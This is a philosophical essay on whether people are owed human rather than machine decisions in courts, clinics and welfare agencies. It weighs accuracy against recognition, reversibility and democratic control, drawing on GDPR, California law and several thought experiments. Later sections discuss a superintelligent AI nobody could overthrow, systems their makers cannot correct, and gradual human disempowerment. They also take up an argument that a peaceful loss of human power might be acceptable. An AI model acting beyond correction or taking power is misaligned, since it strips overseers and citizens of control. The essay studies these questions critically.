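The man Clara marries may want her, rather than a system, to have chosen him, but she doesn't owe him that. A defendant in a criminal court may have a stronger claim. He didn't choose to be there, he could spend years in prison, and he may think the state owes him a human judge even if a machine would judge him more accurately. Lawyers call this claim a right to a human decision. The right would belong to the person affected, so it doesn't depend on whether judges would lose skill or satisfaction if they stopped deciding cases.

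### Bearing the weight

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), defends such a right for at least some grave decisions. She assumes for the sake of argument that the machine reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Her case runs roughly as follows:

1. People owe one another recognition respect, which is the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect due to someone simply as a person.
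2. When a judge, doctor or other person in a position of responsibility faces a grave decision about someone in their care, this respect requires somebody to bear the decision's moral weight.
3. To bear the weight is to endorse the decision for this particular person, knowing what it will do to their life, and to take responsibility for it.
4. Only a moral agent can do this. AI systems are not moral agents of the right kind, because they have no self-consciousness or emotions and don't share human vulnerability.
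5. An official who merely reports a machine's output doesn't bear the weight either.
6. So if a machine makes the decision, the person affected doesn't get the respect due to them, even if the decision is correct.

This differs from Matthias's worry that nobody may be responsible when a learning machine does harm, because here the machine has made no mistake. Susienka thinks that sentencing someone to life in prison ought to weigh on a judge, and that something is wrong with a judge who feels nothing when doing it. One objection is that a machine that tried everybody would at least treat them all as equals. Susienka answers that it would treat them all the same, but none of them would have been tried by a judge who saw them as a fellow human being.

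People who expect AI to become conscious will reject the fourth premise. Her fallback argument is that even a conscious AI would lack the relationships that give judges and doctors their duties. Judges couldn't fulfil their own duty to a defendant by finding someone else who could feel its weight.

The second premise is harder to defend. It draws support from cases like that of a judge who hands down a life sentence between two phone calls without thinking about it. She wrongs the defendant even if the sentence is right. But she wrongs him because she could have paid attention and didn't bother, and a machine can't snub anyone. Any insult would come from the officials who installed the machine, and whether there is one depends on why they installed it. The defendant can fairly say that they didn't take him seriously if they wanted to save money on judges, but not if they were horrified by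 how many innocent people their judges had sent to prison.

### Weapons that pick the right targets

Philosophers have made a similar argument about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser first argue that machines can't make moral judgements, because no list of rules can capture what such judgements require. They then argue that even if they are wrong about this, and a weapon picks its targets at least as well as a conscientious soldier would, its use is still objectionable because the weapon would not be killing for the right reasons.

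Purves and his co-authors compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopath who joins the army. He obeys orders and the laws of war, but the considerations that justify killing an enemy mean nothing to him. Many people would be uneasy about sending him into battle, even if he made no more mistakes than anyone else. The weapon doesn't act for any reasons. They treat this as an objection to be weighed against other considerations, so an army could still be right to use the weapon if it saved enough civilians.

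Some of the unease about the sociopath may come from fear of what he will do when nobody is watching, which is hard to put aside even when he is assumed to be reliable. The commander who launches the weapon may also have good reasons for attacking. Those reasons may be enough if someone only needs a reason to send a weapon that will attack soldiers and spare civilians, but not if someone must have a reason to kill each particular soldier.

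The dead soldier never learns what chose him as a target, so if using the weapon wrongs him, it can't be because he felt ignored. The objection has to be about how others acted toward him rather than his experience. Susienka draws on this literature but thinks courts and hospitals are different. A battle may leave no time for a person to take over, while a judge usually has time to decide and already has duties to the defendant.

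### A judge who could stand in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), the philosopher John Tasioulas also defends a right to a human decision, but he distinguishes sentencing a criminal from diagnosing cancer. A patient mainly wants the right diagnosis and may hardly care whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. With a criminal sentence, people also care how the decision is made. A robot judge might be less biased and more consistent than a human one, but it doesn't share in human solidarity and can't answer for its decision as a human judge can.

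The contrast seems right, and there is another reason for it. When a community convicts a defendant, it tells him that he has done wrong and that it condemns what he did, while a diagnosis doesn't condemn anybody. If only people can condemn one another, a machine might establish that the defendant committed the crime, but a person would still have to condemn him. This supports a human role in criminal trials, though perhaps not in deciding whether he did it, where accuracy matters most. It gives little support to keeping the clinic's doctor in charge of prescriptions.

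In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who judge should be open to judgement themselves. They accept that machines may come to outperform people, and their argument doesn't depend on what machines can feel. A juror who convicts a man of theft could one day be tried for theft herself. Because the roles could be reversed, a trial is a way for citizens to govern themselves. A machine can't be put on trial, so its verdicts come from outside the community that has to live with them. On their view, courts won't be ready for machine judges until machines can also be defendants.

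In practice, the roles are often hard to reverse. An immigration judge who is a citizen can't be deported, and a youth court judge will never be a minor again. Few people believe these courts are illegitimate, and if they are legitimate, reversibility is desirable but not essential. Citizens could also meet the condition by voting for machine judges that would try all of them, including the legislators who passed the law. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that citizens should share the power to apply laws as well as the power to make them. That is a reasonable ideal for how citizens stand toward one another, but an innocent defendant might care more about being acquitted.

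### Responsibility as dignity and as burden

Susienka also argues that people who hand over grave decisions damage their own dignity. She borrows the idea of "effective responsibility" from the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that people develop fully only if they help to shape the values they live by. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to the woman in front of her must ask whether the law is just. People have sometimes decided that a law was unjust, as when Americans refused to return escaped slaves under the Fugitive Slave Act. A machine that predicts what the law requires doesn't raise that question. If officials and citizens no longer have to ask it, she thinks they will lose both the ability to take responsibility for their society and the sense that they should.

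Part of this argument is about accuracy. A program that applied the Fugitive Slave Act perfectly would make no legal errors, yet every one of its decisions would be unjust. She also predicts that people's capacities will decline, but gives no evidence from courts or hospitals that have automated decisions. Even if she is right, a judge's dignity is a weak reason to expose defendants to more mistakes, just as a doctor's sense of achievement is a weak reason to give patients worse drugs.

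Danaher takes the opposite view of some of these decisions. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that it can be good if nobody is responsible. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. Whatever the doctor does, someone with a strong claim to live will die. Danaher describes three ways in which people cope with such choices. They may tell themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, make the choice and suffer for it, or pass it to someone else. Passing it to another person only moves the suffering, but a machine doesn't suffer. He thinks people can gain this advantage only if they stop trying to find somebody to hold responsible.

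He is most convincing when neither option is better than the other. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some American hospitals used lotteries to allocate scarce drugs. Nobody bore the moral weight of choosing one patient over another, yet the hospitals don't seem to have disrespected the patients who lost. This is a counterexample to Susienka's second premise if she means it to cover every grave decision. But she could say that the hospital staff bore the weight of choosing a lottery and of telling the patients who lost. A criminal trial is also a different kind of decision, because the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, and deciding the verdict by lottery would be outrageous.

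### Huq's four grounds

The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against the right, though Susienka names him as another advocate of it. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) discusses government programs that make predictions, for example about who will commit a crime while on bail. People design all such programs, so a right to some human involvement would be trivial to satisfy. Huq therefore takes the right to mean that a person must look at the case, either after the machine has dealt with it or instead of the machine. He considers four possible grounds for the right and finds all of them insufficient.

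Machines generally make fewer errors than people on tasks that both can do. A program's errors may fall unevenly on different racial groups, and mathematicians have shown that a bail program generally can't equalise every measure of false alarms at once. But Huq points out that returning to human judges doesn't solve this, because their errors can be just as uneven and more numerous.

*The interests of the person affected.* People may want to take part in decisions about them. Huq replies that a hearing can be degrading. An official may rank people in a few minutes, discuss their failings in public, or dislike them, and some people would rather deal with a machine. This answers only part of Susienka's argument, because she is concerned with how others ought to treat a defendant, which may not match how he feels about it. But a hurried, contemptuous judge doesn't meet her standard. Her argument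 therefore supports a right to a conscientious human judge, which many courts don't provide now.

People may also have information that the machine lacks. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor, and she was refused housing assistance until one conscientious official looked into it. Huq thinks this story is misleading because it leaves out the other people who would appeal. Some of them don't deserve the benefit, and officials can't always tell which. People with money and education are also more likely to appeal. His main example is American sentencing, where differences between judges grew sharply after the Supreme Court let federal judges depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too. He acknowledges that differences between judges aren't necessarily errors, but he sees little sign that the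 extra discretion helped defendants.

Another of his examples is more favourable to human review. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he describes MiDAS, a system that Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment claims. It tagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, and about 85 per cent of the tags were wrong. When officials worked with the system, about 44 per cent were wrong, which he calls not much better than flipping a coin. But if few claims are fraudulent, someone who picked claims by flipping a coin would be wrong about nearly all of them. Unless the officials had easier cases, they roughly halved the share of accusations that were false. This is a good reason to want human review until someone has shown that a machine is reliable, though it doesn't affect the argument about reliable machines.

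Some think the state must give reasons for what it does to people and must judge them as individuals. Huq replies that the state often gives no reasons, such as when a court declines to hear an appeal, and that a program's designers settle its reasons in advance. The first reply is weak because the state may owe people reasons more often than it gives them.

His answer about individual treatment is better. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith in which a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend believes it because she is looking at it. If the screen had been another colour, she would have noticed, whereas the owner would still have believed it was blue. This difference matters when a court decides what someone did. If courts convicted people because of the groups they belonged to, obeying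 the law wouldn't protect anyone from conviction, so the threat of punishment wouldn't deter people from breaking it.

Susienka says that she deserves a judgement about her own case, not a report about people who resemble her in a few ways. That is a good reason to insist on evidence about the particular case. It applies to human judges as well as machines, because a human judge can rely on generalisations about young men, and a machine can examine fingerprints and camera footage from the case.

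Human decisions affect people beyond the individual case. They slow the state down, leave room for the law to develop, and may prevent large organisations from gaining too much power. Huq takes these effects seriously but doubts that individuals can secure them by separately demanding human decisions. He thinks audits and direct limits on concentrated power are more promising.

Instead of a right to a human decision, he tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". The machine must not rely on flawed data, must meet common industry standards for performance, and must be compatible with due process, privacy and equality. In Psyche, he proposes that auditors or an ombudsman enforce this right, because a lawsuit deals with one person's case and may not reveal a fault that affects thousands.

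Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, reads him as defending a right to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Coglianese adds that many people like automated services. For example, customers who have used eBay's automated dispute system are more likely to return to the site than those who never had a dispute. He thinks people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions, as Lobel already does. But eBay disputes don't involve condemning anyone, so the example is little evidence about criminal trials.

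Huq makes two concessions to his opponents. He thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, which include much of what happens in a trial, because he doesn't expect them to be able to make such decisions in the foreseeable future. This objection wouldn't apply to a machine that could. He also allows that machines may be unsuitable if the main purpose of a decision is to assign blame. This second objection is close to Tasioulas's reason for treating a criminal sentence differently from a diagnosis, and it would still apply to a better machine.

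### What the law requires

European law already contains a version of the right to a human decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

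The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus package would change Article 22. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights that a company could justify an automated decision merely by designing its service to depend on one. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once the Parliament has agreed its own position, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

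California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that from 1 July 2027, an employer may rely "primarily" on an automated system to dismiss or discipline a worker, but a person must corroborate the system's output, using the information behind it or other evidence such as personnel records. If nobody can, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output. The law is therefore narrower than the ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone that CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a broader bill that would also have covered hiring and promotion.

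PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another California measure bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. If the invented clinic were in California, it probably couldn't let its program prescribe on its own, no matter how good the program's record was.

Neither Article 22 nor the dismissal law requires what Susienka asks for, because a manager can corroborate that a worker missed twelve shifts without thinking about what losing the job will do to her.

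### What a signature adds

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, policies and official documents that call for human oversight. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials must have discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". Organisations can get round the first kind by having someone approve whatever the machine produces. The others depend on people being able to tell when to overrule the machine, and Green finds that people mostly can't.

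People often do a poor job of overseeing programs. Police in London who checked the matches made by a live face recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrule programs that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and they have been harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Explaining a program's output doesn't reliably help, and can make people trust it even when it is wrong. Some overseers do better. In one evaluation, child welfare staff in Pennsylvania caught many of a program's errors. The evidence dates from 2022 or earlier, and some of it concerns poor programs. But a better program may make oversight harder, because the overseer has to find the mistakes of something that does the task better than she does.

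The official who signs may also take the blame. In a 2019 report for the Council of Europe, which Susienka quotes, Karen Yeung warns that human supervisors may become "moral crumple zones", people who have only partial control over a system but take the blame when it goes wrong. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false face recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and he was among those responsible for using it.

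When a machine is reliable, requiring human sign-off can force a choice between accuracy and recognition. A judge who approves every verdict without considering it adds no errors, but she hasn't endorsed anything in Susienka's sense. To endorse a verdict and offer the defendant recognition, she must consider the case and be free to disagree. If she uses that freedom, she will make the verdicts less accurate unless she is good at choosing when to overrule the machine.

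Green would require agencies to show in writing that a program is suitable and that any human oversight of it works, and to get public approval before using it. This would make agency leaders answer for the system, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone took responsibility for the verdict on a particular defendant.

### An innocent defendant's choice

Suppose Owen is on trial for a robbery he didn't commit and faces five years in prison if convicted. The court lets him choose between a human judge and a machine. The judge is conscientious and would give him all the recognition anyone could ask for, but she convicts ten of every hundred innocent defendants, while the machine convicts four.

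With the human judge, Owen's risk of wrongful conviction is six percentage points higher. Over a 60-month sentence, that adds an average of 3.6 months of undeserved imprisonment. He might accept this if being judged by a machine seemed unbearable to him. It would be harder to justify the state making that choice for him. Respecting someone as a person surely includes caring whether he is innocent, so it would be odd for the state to knowingly give him the less accurate judge for the sake of his dignity. Susienka allows for this, since she accepts that a machine may sometimes be the best option overall and asks people to be honest about what they lose by using it.

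His choice also affects other people. Suppose the judge acquits 15 per cent of guilty defendants and the machine acquits 5 per cent. Guilty defendants would then prefer the judge, while innocent ones would mostly prefer the machine. Choosing a human judge would look like a sign of guilt, and the court would have to forbid anyone to infer guilt from it, as American courts do when a defendant declines to testify. A right to a human judge would also help some robbers go free, which would harm their victims.

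The court could instead convict only if the judge and the machine both find the defendant guilty. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| | Innocent people convicted (of 100) | Guilty people acquitted (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 4 | 45 |
| Judge alone | 10 | 135 |
| Both must convict | 0.4 | 173 |

If the judge also makes every mistake the machine makes, the last row becomes 4 and 135. Either way, nobody goes to prison unless a person has endorsed the conviction, and innocent defendants are at least as safe as with the machine alone. The judge would have to reach her verdict before seeing the machine's, or she might just agree with it.

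This arrangement gives Owen both recognition and accuracy, but it exposes the public to many more wrongful acquittals. Criminal courts already accept some wrongful acquittals to protect the innocent, so the arrangement may be justified in a robbery trial. Other decisions don't have such a clearly safe default. A clinic can't avoid harm by withholding a drug whenever the doctor and the program disagree. The victims of a robbery may also want a person to have considered their case before the robber goes free, and Susienka notes that judges have duties of respect to victims too.

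### Whether the right can be waived

If Owen chooses the machine, he gives up his right to a human judge. People can usually give up rights that exist for their benefit. American defendants who plead guilty give up their right to a trial, and Article 22 lets people consent to an automated decision. Susienka doesn't want to stop anyone from having an AI judge. She mentions that people who have suffered bias in their country's courts might have good reason to prefer one.

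Some lawyers think that people can't waive their dignity. In 1995, France's highest administrative court upheld a ban on dwarf-throwing, a bar entertainment, although the man being thrown wanted to keep his job. The court held that the show was an affront to human dignity regardless of his consent. A similar ruling would force Owen to accept a higher risk of prison in the name of respecting him. The French decision was controversial even though the man lost only his job, and it would be much harder to justify a ruling that could mean years in prison.

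A better reason to limit waivers is that the right may not exist only for the defendant's benefit. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson see human judgement as part of how citizens govern themselves, so Owen can't waive it on everyone's behalf. American law treats juries a little like this, since a defendant in a federal court needs the agreement of the prosecution and the court to be tried by a judge without a jury. Susienka's argument about effective responsibility also supports limiting waivers, because judges would get just as little practice at taking responsibility if every defendant had freely chosen the machine. This is hard to reconcile with her willingness to let people have AI judges. She could say that what the state owes a defendant matters more than what judges gain from judging him, which seems right when he is the one who may go to prison.

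A waiver also means little if the alternative is bad enough. If Owen would wait 18 months in jail for a human judge but could have the machine decide tomorrow, he might choose the machine even if it were no more accurate. For his waiver to mean something, the court would have to offer both on similar terms and tell him both error rates. Offering similar terms may become difficult if most defendants choose the machine, because the state will then have little reason to keep paying for judges whom few people use. Defendants who still want a human judge could then wait much longer, even if everyone who chose the machine chose sensibly.

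## What many separate delegations do to a society

If defendants in Owen's court each sensibly chose the machine, the court could end up with too few human judges, though no defendant had voted for that. A society can lose something this way through thousands of separate delegations, even if each one is reasonable.

### A thousand agencies and one school

Suppose a country has 1,000 welfare agencies. Each has ten trained caseworkers, who together decide 10,000 claims a year and get 9,000 of them right. A program would get 9,200 right, and an agency that adopted it would need only two caseworkers, to handle complaints. All caseworkers train at the same national school and work for 20 years, so the agencies together need 500 new caseworkers a year. Each agency that delegates reduces that need by 0.4. The school needs at least 300 new students a year to stay open, so it closes when the 501st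 agency delegates. Twenty years later the last caseworkers retire, and from then on no agency can take the work back without rebuilding the profession.

This would matter even if the program stayed just as accurate. Its supplier could triple the price, or voters could decide that they want people to judge claims. Suppose that being able to take the work back is worth as much to each agency's claimants as 300 correct decisions a year. If every agency delegates, each agency's claimants gain 200 correct decisions a year but lose that ability, so they are all worse off than if no agency had delegated.

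Yet no agency has a reason to refuse the program. A director doesn't know how many students the school needs, and might estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance that her own decision will close it. She therefore expects her claimants to gain 200 correct decisions and lose the equivalent of 0.3. Across all 1,000 agencies, the expected loss from her decision is 300, which is more than the gain, but she answers only for her own claimants. If she refuses, she has to explain 200 avoidable mistakes a year, and the other agencies' decisions will probably close the school anyway.

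If being able to take the work back were worth only 100 correct decisions a year, the agencies would be right to delegate and let the school close. The example shows that decisions that are each good on their own can add up to a bad outcome, but we would need real figures to know whether they do.

### Decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* that public decisions can become more accurate and yet lose the legitimacy that gives a government the right to impose them. By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how far people can take part in them.

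Danaher models his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know most. Estlund thinks epistocracy would be illegitimate, because a government has to justify itself to citizens by reasons they can understand. It would seem right only if results were all that mattered and some people were better at getting them. Danaher applies the same standard to algorithms. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that the more a government relies on algorithms, the less people can do either.

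Danaher illustrates this with an Amazon warehouse. People used to store similar things together, so anyone could learn where to look. Amazon's program puts each item wherever there is space, even beside very different products. The workers know that this is more efficient, but they can't find anything unless the program plots a route for them. Danaher fears that government could also move from systems that are easy to understand to systems that nobody understands.

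Danaher says citizens need to know more than what a system is for. In his view, a taxpayer who knows that a program picks out likely tax evaders, but not how, isn't respected as an equal, because she has to be able to examine and criticise the factors the program uses, though not every detail of its workings. He sees three obstacles to this. The law often protects the programs as trade secrets, people may be unable to tell why a system that learns from data produces an output, and each program depends on many others.

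One objection is that people already live under decisions they can't follow. Few voters understand how a central bank sets interest rates, or why a regulator approved one drug and rejected another. Danaher answers that this is a compromise we should escape if we can, and that algorithms may widen the gap between those who understand and those who don't. But this doesn't explain why we should tolerate the present compromise and not the next one. A better answer is that economists outside the bank can follow its reasoning and tell the public when they think it is wrong. Citizens lose that check if nobody can follow a program's reasoning. Outsiders can still test the program on thousands of sample cases, which they can't do with a central banker, so they may know more about how well it performs even if they know less about its reasons.

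*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* also finds Danaher's argument too simple, arguing that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of the government's duties to them. This seems right. Drivers have little to complain about if a program times the traffic lights in a way no one can explain, but a woman can't appeal properly if a program denies her a benefit and nobody can tell her why.

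Danaher doesn't recommend giving the programs up. He thinks both procedures and results matter to legitimacy, and that algorithms can help an understaffed tax office catch evaders and may be less biased than its officials. He also doesn't think the usual remedies work well. Human review fails if the reviewers can't understand the system, and if only experts can, citizens end up deferring to the experts. He considers giving everyone a personal AI assistant to explain the other systems, but objects that people would depend on whoever built it, and that the best teams of people and computers in chess were those in which the person deferred more to the computer. In 2016 he thought such assistants could be built soon, and chatbots now explain official letters to anyone who asks. If an explanation accurately describes how the system works, the citizen can understand the decision for herself, as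 Danaher wanted, but she can't easily check that it is accurate.

### Who decides, and by what right

A program can be accurate and easy to understand and still be controlled by the wrong people. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) gives that name to automated systems that some people use to exercise power over others, by determining what those others can know, what they can get and which options are open to them. Examples include search engines, systems that allocate housing or visas, and programs that advise judges on bail.

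Lazar thinks such power calls for a justification even when it does good, for three reasons. It can limit people's freedom, it puts some people above others who should be their equals, and it can stop a community from shaping its own life together. Good results might outweigh these objections, but they don't answer them. To answer them, power has to pass three tests:

- *What* it is for: the ends must be justified.
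- *How* people exercise it: they should treat like cases alike, give reasons, and let those affected contest decisions and remove officials who persistently misuse their power.
- *Who* exercises it: they must have the authority to do so, and the more an institution matters in people's lives, the more that authority should come from them.

The program in the 1,000 agencies does well on the first test, but its accuracy is irrelevant to the other two. If all the agencies buy it from one company, an engineer there may decide how strictly the whole country treats people who submit a form late. Lazar gives a similar example from American courts. Northpointe sold a program called COMPAS that predicts who will reoffend, and the company's chief executive could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Previously, a person could have such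 influence only through legislatures and courts.

Lazar's best example of the third test comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities wanted phone apps to trace infected people's contacts, but the apps worked properly only with a Bluetooth system that Google and Apple had designed. The two companies chose a design that protected privacy but couldn't help officials tracing contacts by hand. Lazar says the decision wasn't theirs to make, even if they struck the right balance.

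However, the executives of two companies made that choice, not a machine, and the complaint would be the same if they had done the work by hand. Lazar's argument therefore requires the agencies to make sure that someone with public authority sets the program's rules and that claimants can challenge the results, but it doesn't require them to keep human caseworkers.

### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to revive an old idea of freedom that has the same requirement. He and other "republicans" (the name refers to the Roman republic, not the American party) think people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them, which the more familiar view of freedom denies. Their example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave isn't free, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it. Pettit calls this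 domination. One person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the people subjected to it have no control over it, so a friend who locks up the drinks at an alcoholic's request interferes with him without dominating him.

This challenges the case for reliable AI, because a kind master also treats people reliably well. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the argument to a superintelligent AI, one far cleverer than people in almost every field. Many researchers hope to make such a system friendly, but Sparrow replies that it would still have the power to do whatever it liked with us, so we would be like the pets of a kind owner. It might ask what we wanted and act on our answers, but nobody could overthrow it if it stopped, whereas governments have to listen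 to their citizens partly because citizens can overthrow them. Even a guarantee that it would never want to harm us wouldn't be enough for Sparrow, because it could still harm us if it wanted to.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) answers Sparrow's argument by applying it to God. A perfectly good God would also have unlimited power over people who couldn't control or remove him. If Sparrow's argument works, we should hope that no such God exists, so anyone who hopes that one does must reject a step in the argument. Luck also notes that Pettit himself wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain a republic free from domination.

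The comparison won't persuade someone who is happy to hope that there is no God. Others would most naturally reject the premise that we should never want anything to dominate us. They can agree that living under an uncontrollable power makes people less free, but still think that a perfectly good one would be worth the loss of freedom. Domination is then a serious drawback of relying on AI that the benefits could outweigh. But God is good by definition in Luck's argument, whereas a program's good record on welfare claims is evidence only of how well it decides those claims.

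A welfare program is also far from a superintelligence. It has no plans of its own and doesn't resist being switched off. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, think that programs like this can make people freer. According to Hamilton's summary in *Digital Domination* (2025), they argue that an algorithm can't dominate anyone because it has no will, and that it replaces the discretion of officials, who do have wills, as well as moods and prejudices. A claimant who had to please her caseworker no longer has to please anyone. Sparks and Jayaram add the condition that the algorithm must not simply pass on the will of its creators. If a bank uses one to decide who gets a loan, citizens need enough influence over the bank's officials to challenge its decisions.

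Hamilton thinks the companies behind social media and online advertising fail this condition. They can influence what users buy and believe, while users have almost no power over the companies. National governments struggle to hold the companies to account because they operate across borders and change their products faster than regulators can respond. If he is right, the executives dominate users through the algorithms.

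This doesn't rule out a machine being the master. Lazar suggests that a system very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could have acted otherwise, and isn't under anyone else's effective control. It needn't be conscious or a moral agent. He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already exercise power over their users. That is doubtful while the companies that make them can retrain or withdraw them, because by his own test the companies then hold at least a large part of the power. The claim would be more plausible for a system that its makers couldn't correct.

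For the welfare agencies, the republican objection is about whoever can change the program. Claimants escape domination if they can appeal, if independent auditors can inspect the program, and if voters can stop using it or replace the people who set its rules. None of this requires a person to decide each claim. But once the caseworkers have gone, voters can no longer credibly threaten to stop using the program, and its supplier can dictate terms. On the republican view, that power is domination even if the supplier never uses it.

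### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that much of people's power over governments and companies comes from being needed by them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a company needs workers and customers. People can withhold their work, leave, or refuse an order, so institutions have had to take some account of what people want. Elections and laws matter too, but they also depend on this need. If AI does the work and makes the decisions, institutions can neglect people with much less harm to themselves.

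Kulveit and his co-authors think people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI seizes power or does its job badly, and they regard such a loss as an existential catastrophe. Each employer or ministry replaces people with AI because the AI works better, and these changes then reinforce one another. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has more reason to please them than to please citizens who pay little tax, and AI-made news and entertainment may affect what those citizens ask for.

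Countries that depend on oil revenue are a rough test of the idea. Many of their governments rely little on taxing their citizens and give them little say. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. Institutions may therefore outlast some of the pressures that helped create them. The comparison is imperfect because Norway has always needed people to staff its hospitals, army and oil rigs.

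One critic, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, calls the economic part of the argument "unconvincing as stated". The critic thinks it's worth considering whether moderately misaligned systems could disempower people without seeking power, but isn't persuaded that this is plausible. People who lose their jobs to AI don't necessarily lose their incomes, since they could live on shares, savings or benefits, as pensioners do now. This is a good answer to the claim that they must become poor, but a weaker answer to the claim that they would lose power. Shares and benefits are worth something only while governments protect property and keep paying, and it's unclear why governments would go on doing that for people they don't need.

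Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that Kulveit and his co-authors treat technology as if it developed by itself and people merely put up with the results. In their account, feedback only makes the problem worse, so society slides toward disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise, resist and change course, perhaps long before the technology arrives, because they respond to what they think is coming. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. California's law on automated dismissals is the sort of response he has in mind.

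Jedlička is right that the future is more open than a single trend suggests. But the welfare agencies delegated their decisions one at a time, and none of them could foresee the result. People who oppose a change also need something to bargain with. Factory workers won better conditions partly by going on strike, and a strike does little if machines can keep the factory running. Jedlička's historical examples of people redirecting technology come from a world in which institutions needed those people, so the examples are weaker evidence about a world in which institutions can do without them.

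Matthew Barnett has questioned whether the outcome would be bad. Replying to Kulveit on the Effective Altruism Forum, he pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution and that few people regret it. He suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could also be good from an impartial point of view. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, who were at least as entitled to it. The comparison holds only if the AI systems that gained power had interests that count morally, or if people did better without power than with it, and the aristocrats' example can't establish either.

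### Taking the work back

A democracy could hand over decisions deliberately. If a parliament debated the welfare program, approved its rules and voted to adopt it, the decision would have the authority that Google and Apple lacked. If parliament rejected the program and kept all the caseworkers, the example implies 200,000 more wrong decisions every year, many of which would deny help to people who qualify. Those people would still depend on officials whose reasoning they seldom see.

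This reply is strong as long as a later parliament can reverse the vote. A vote that later voters can't undo raises the same kind of problem as Mill's example of a man who sells himself into slavery. Using a single program to decide welfare claims wouldn't take away a nation's ability to govern itself, but if courts, tax offices, schools and hospitals had all delegated their decisions too, later votes might have no effect.

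The agencies could keep the decision reversible and still get most of the benefit. Suppose the law required each agency to employ six caseworkers. Two would handle complaints and four would decide 4,000 of the 10,000 claims, while the program decided the rest. Together the agencies would need 300 new caseworkers a year, just enough to keep the school open. Each agency would get 9,120 claims right, keeping 120 of the 200 extra correct decisions. If the agencies had to stop using the program, the caseworkers could immediately take over most of the claims and help train the rest of the staff.

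Keeping the ability to change course leaves 80 wrong decisions a year at each agency, and the people who suffer them may fairly ask why they should. The arrangement is justified only if being able to take the work back is worth more to each agency's claimants than 80 correct decisions a year. It also has to be compulsory, because a director who thought her own agency very unlikely to determine whether the school stays open would expect her claimants to gain if she let four caseworkers go. If she did, the school would close, because it has no students to spare.

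Timing the law is harder. Danaher observes that it may be very difficult to add human review once opaque systems dominate a field, so Parliament would have to pass the law before the 501st agency delegated. Few voters would be demanding it then, because claimants would be getting better decisions than ever and nobody would yet have lost anything. If Susienka is right that citizens who no longer judge their laws stop feeling responsible for them, even fewer would demand it with each year that the program ran well.

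## How to weigh accuracy against the value of deciding

Each welfare agency could keep the ability to take its work back from the machine by accepting 80 more wrong decisions a year. Whether it should depends on how much that ability is worth. The other objections that still hold when the machine is reliable lead to similar comparisons. Clara would give up some chance of a good job to choose it herself, and Owen might accept a higher risk of prison to be judged by a person.

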